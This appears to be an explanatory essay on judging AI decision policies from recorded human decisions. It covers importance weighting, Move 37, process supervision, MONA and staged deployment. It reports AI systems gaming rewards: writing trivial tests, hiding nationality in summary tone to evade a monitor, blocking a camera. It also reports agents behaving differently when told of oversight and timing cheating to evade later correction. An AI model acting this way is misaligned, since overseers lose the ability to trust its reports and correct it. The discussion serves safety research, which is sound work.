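The main tests used four benchmarks covering question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Likelihood ratios between the old and new agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which rules out ordinary weighting. The researchers made five versions of each new agent, which acted at random in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps, and compared each method's estimated ranking of the versions with the true ranking. Across six comparisons, the simulator's rank correlation averaged 0.82 and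 was never below 0.67. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, fitted Q evaluation 0.10 and ordinary weighting −0.61.

Five of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, so the uncertainty is large. For one household-task agent, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Telling a competent agent from one that acts at random half the time is easier than telling two competent agents apart. The correlations measure ranking, so they don't show whether the estimated values are accurate. The method feeds its simulated pages directly into the new agent's internal representation of text, so it can't evaluate a model that is available only through a company's interface.

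All four benchmarks are test environments, and the researchers got the true scores by running the agents in them. For tasks like these, running the new agent is a better evaluation than using a learned simulator. A simulator would be more useful for an agent that places real orders or emails real people, if no test copy of its environment exists. But like any simulator fitted to a log, it can be unreliable for behaviour the log doesn't cover, and the experiments did not include agents whose behaviour lay entirely outside the log.

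## Can recorded outcomes judge an AI whose strategies no human has tried?

Suppose a company is considering using an AI to decide which research projects to fund. Managers have made these decisions for 20 years, reviewing 100 proposals a year, and the company records each funded project's profit ten years after the decision. The directors want to know whether the AI would do better than the managers.

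This is an off-policy evaluation problem in which the managers are the logging policy, the AI is the target policy, and the ten-year profit is the outcome. The same description fits most cases where an AI takes over decisions from people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

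The closest work seems to be *agent-risk* (2026), which uses logs to judge changes to AI agents. The decisions in its logs were not randomised, and where the logs don't cover a change, the method gives bounds instead of a single estimate.

### What the managers' records leave out

Ten-year profits are known only for the first ten years of decisions, so half of the 2,000 records have no outcome yet. Short-term stand-ins, covered earlier, can fill some of this gap. Other outcomes can never be observed. If a government follows a plan to prevent a war and no war breaks out, nobody learns whether there would have been one without the plan.

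Overlap is a bigger problem. A better strategy is often one that people did not choose, so the log has the least data on the decisions where the AI could add the most. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 older proposals were for projects far outside the company's field, and managers funded such projects 2% of the time. If the AI would have funded all 50, the estimate for those decisions depends on the outcome of about one project, which gets a weight of 50. If managers never funded such projects, the log has no outcomes to weight. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats actions that appear nowhere in the log as a harder problem than ordinary gaps in overlap.

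The records also omit the managers' reasons. They may have funded that one unusual project because they knew its team was brilliant, in which case its profit is a poor guide to the other 49.

An AI can also change the conditions that the log describes. One company using it may find projects that rivals overlook, but if a thousand companies use the same AI, they will fund the same kinds of project and compete away the profits, much as investors did with published trading strategies.

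The AI's own behaviour may change too. *agent-risk* predicted the effect of an oversight gate, a check on an agent's run, by replaying old logs. When the gate was added without notice to the agent, the results were compatible with the prediction. When the prompt announced the gate, more runs ended in an abort than the replay had predicted, on the same tasks and with the same random seeds.

Searching many plans also introduces the optimizer's curse: the highest estimate tends to be too high. In the earlier example, where every policy was worth 0.5, the highest of 100 estimates averaged 0.625. If an AI scored a million such plans, the highest estimate would average about 0.74.

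Testing an AI's judgement on a fixed set of answers doesn't avoid these problems. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that such a test generally can't establish how risky the AI will be in use, because the AI will then write its own answers. An AI could reliably pick the more honest of two answers and still write dishonest ones.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

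Google's account of the match put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Both figures presumably come from a model of human play rather than a count of past games, because Go has about $10^{170}$ possible positions and these two had almost certainly never occurred before.

A human would occasionally play AlphaGo's move 37, about one time in 10,000, so overlap holds in principle. But to evaluate a policy that always plays it, importance sampling would give each matching record a weight of 10,000. Even if human players had reached that exact position 10,000 times, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had played the move.

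A human who had played AlphaGo's move would then have continued the game as humans do, but the move's value depended on what AlphaGo did next. If a human expert would have chosen each of AlphaGo's next 50 moves half the time, the weight on a recorded game containing those moves is multiplied by $2^{50}$, or about a million billion. Plain weighting had trouble with far smaller weights in Li's benchmark, where its failure rate rose from 8% to 32% when the logging policy favoured different actions from the target policy.

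Confounding could also make the few matching records misleading. Most people who play a one-in-10,000 move are probably beginners making a mistake, so they would tend to lose.

AlphaGo didn't need records of human games to find out whether its moves were good. Hassabis says it learned from human games, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Each produced a clear result, and losing one did no harm. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the reward in Go is perfectly specified, because winning is exactly what the designers wanted.

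Mathematics has the same advantage when a computer can check the answers, so even a completely new strategy can be easy to judge. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Hassabis gives another example that doesn't have this advantage. An AI "co-scientist" proposed a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that matched one researchers had spent years developing and confirming in experiments. The match is good evidence about the system, but it was available only because researchers had already confirmed the hypothesis. A hypothesis nobody had tested would have needed its own experiments.

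The company's directors can't replay the last 20 years, and ten-year profit may not be all they care about. If the AI's funding plan makes no sense to them, it may be a good strategy that people never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the measure of success doesn't work for such unfamiliar plans. Farquhar and colleagues argue that we can't assume people can tell which it is.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. If a plan that people can't understand would gain as much by succeeding as it would lose by failing, it is worth trying whenever it is more likely to succeed than fail. If failure would lose 20 times as much as success would gain, the plan is worth trying only if it has more than a 95% chance of success.

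### Judging the steps instead of the result

In an essay for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue that developers should supervise an AI's process rather than its outcomes. One reason is that outcome data for policy decisions or forecasts decades ahead are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. The other is that AI systems trained on an outcome measure will eventually game it. If compromising a sensor raises the score more easily than doing the task well, training will favour compromising the sensor.

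Engineers had no past outcomes for the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

Judging a plan's steps separately can restore overlap between the AI's choices and the recorded ones, because a new plan may consist of familiar steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps and people would choose each one 30% of the time. The whole plan has a propensity of about 1 in 170,000, but each step appears in nearly a third of the relevant records. An evaluator therefore has plenty of data to judge the plan from its steps, provided the steps don't interact in ways that are missing from the records.

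Process supervision therefore suits plans that combine familiar steps in a new way, such as a literature review that applies standard checks to far more papers than a person could read. It helps much less when a single step is new, as with AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts at first misjudged from the board position.

Better-equipped judges might make fewer such errors. Bowman and colleagues suggest studying this with tasks that specialists can do but ordinary people and the AI systems of the time can't. In their experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model or people alone. The researchers use specialists' answers to check who was right, so the design can't show how well people judge strategies that no specialist has thought of.

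### Rewarding foresight

*MONA* stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It is a training method that aims to keep an AI to strategies its overseers understand, even if they can't recognise bad behaviour when they see it. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the expected total reward from that step to the end:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H\big].$$

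MONA instead maximises

$$r_t + f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may base the forecast on the AI's explanation, a prediction market or months of research, but not on what actually happened after the action. The AI then gains nothing from an early action that makes cheating possible later, unless the overseer approves of that action.

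Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

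In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced near-perfect decisions with almost no penalties, although decisions that accurate should have required using nationality. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and swapping the labels made no difference.

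The third was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one block in, as intended.

The researchers designed these settings to make cheating easy to observe, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The experiments show that the method can work, but not how much it would reduce performance in a realistic task.

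MONA resembles the direct method, with a person's foresight as the outcome model. A doubly robust estimator would correct the model with real outcomes, but here that would bring the cheating back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal.

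The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In some runs, the programming model wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. A reader of the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah asked whether an AI would learn actions that look good to its judges but achieve nothing. One reply was that an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a website sees the resulting page before judging the next action, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake. That is more reassuring for booking a restaurant table than for a research project whose failure takes ten years to appear.

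MONA also gives up good strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce move 37 with MONA. They consider the method unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses another restriction, similar to the pessimism described earlier. Several overseers score each proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the AI's own score for the proposal loses a penalty that grows with the differences between each overseer's two scores. Suppose the AI scores a new plan at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.5, while three overseers score the baseline at 0.5 and the new plan at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the penalty is half the total difference of 0.9, the new plan's score falls to 0.45 and the AI keeps to the baseline. A stronger penalty makes the AI safer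 only if the baseline is safe, and it also rules out more of the plans that people have wrongly dismissed.

### Learning from results

Supervising an AI without looking at results may make it less capable. A manager who reads an engineer's code but never runs it will miss bugs, and the better the engineer gets, the more good ideas the manager will miss. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on outcomes has usually worked better in machine learning. Researchers began with structured systems for vision and language, then replaced them with systems trained end to end, which work much better on standard benchmarks.

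A commenter on Ought's essay expected maintainers of a process-based system to face strong pressure to optimise it for results. Another replied that training only on results risks bad behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, which the maintainers would also want to avoid.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an AI can't discover strategies its raters underestimate if people score its actions before seeing the consequences. An AI trained to match expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it took experiments to get beyond them. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measured effects, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor.

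One proposal is to replace the old log with a new one, recorded while the AI acts. The new log shows how the AI's own policy performs, which removes the overlap problem. But somebody has to bear the consequences of the AI's mistakes while it learns, and the recorded outcome has to reflect what people care about.

Silver and Sutton address the second condition by letting user feedback adjust the reward, so developers can gradually correct a badly chosen goal. They accept that the goal may still not perfectly match what people want, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. The MONA experiments give reason to doubt that correction will be easy, because the trained models did well on the recorded outcome and badly on the real one.

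Correcting such problems later can also backfire. Suppose developers discover some cheating a month after it happens and train the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that take longer than a month to discover. The first month's records would look the same in either case.

Silver and Sutton's argument is stronger for decisions such as exercise advice, where results are quick and measurable and mistakes are tolerable, while Stuhlmüller and Byun's is stronger for slow, one-off decisions, where there is little experience to learn from. Silver and Sutton themselves note that a new drug still needs trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays may slow AI progress.

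### Small trials and staged deployment

A randomised trial creates the records the old log lacks. The company could randomly assign each proposal to the AI or the managers. This would remove confounding by the managers' private reasons, and the directors wouldn't need to understand the AI's strategy.

A trial needs many decisions. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 projects in each group. If the company funds 20 projects a year, that means about 40 years of funding, plus a ten-year wait for the last results. A health assistant with 100,000 users could finish a similar trial in weeks. Trials therefore suit frequent decisions that affect separate people and have early results. They can't settle whether a country should adopt a particular constitution, because there is only one country to test it on.

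Small trials are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If an AI's strategy causes a disaster in one use out of 1,000, 300 trial uses have a 74% chance of passing without one. After 300 uses with no disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per use is about 1%.

Staged deployment gives the AI a small share of decisions and increases it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from problems that appear early, and it works best if participants in each stage are chosen at random, since volunteers may differ from everyone else. But the stages have to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a company gives the AI 1% of decisions and doubles its share every three months. The AI makes every decision after 21 months, so a harm that takes two years to appear would be found only after human managers had stopped making decisions.

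An early stage also can't reveal effects that depend on scale, such as the congestion that the navigation app caused. If the AI's behaviour depends on whether it has been told about oversight, as in the *agent-risk* experiment, a closely watched early stage may not represent normal use.

### Simulators and AI forecasters

Simulators work well for games, formal proofs, and software that developers can run in a test environment. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered Go, StarCraft and other games in simulation, but that this success didn't extend to open-ended real-world problems. They propose that an agent build a model of the world and keep correcting it from experience.

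Until the agent has tried a strategy, its model's predictions about that strategy have the same weakness as those of any simulator fitted to a log. Training in a simulator can still be safer than training in the real world because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, it gives an AI no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator lacks.

The directors could instead use a second AI's forecasts of each project's profit as the outcome model. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this as a way to approve more strategies than the overseer understands, but warn that the overseer must then worry about the forecaster's reliability and motives. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

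The directors can check a forecaster only against recorded outcomes. A test on the managers' old decisions measures the forecaster's accuracy on projects that people chose to fund, and a language model may have already read how those projects turned out. A good result would be evidence about similar projects, but much weaker evidence about the 49 unusual proposals the managers rejected, where the directors most need help.

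Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a more limited use, in which people first judge which actions look good and a forecaster of long-term results chooses among them. This makes the optimizer's curse much smaller. If five approved plans are equally good, the forecast for the chosen plan is too high by about 1.2 standard errors on average, compared with 4.9 when choosing among a million. The forecaster's mistakes can also do less harm, because a person has already found every candidate acceptable. But a plan like move 37 would never reach the forecaster, because the people choosing the candidates would have rejected it as a mistake.
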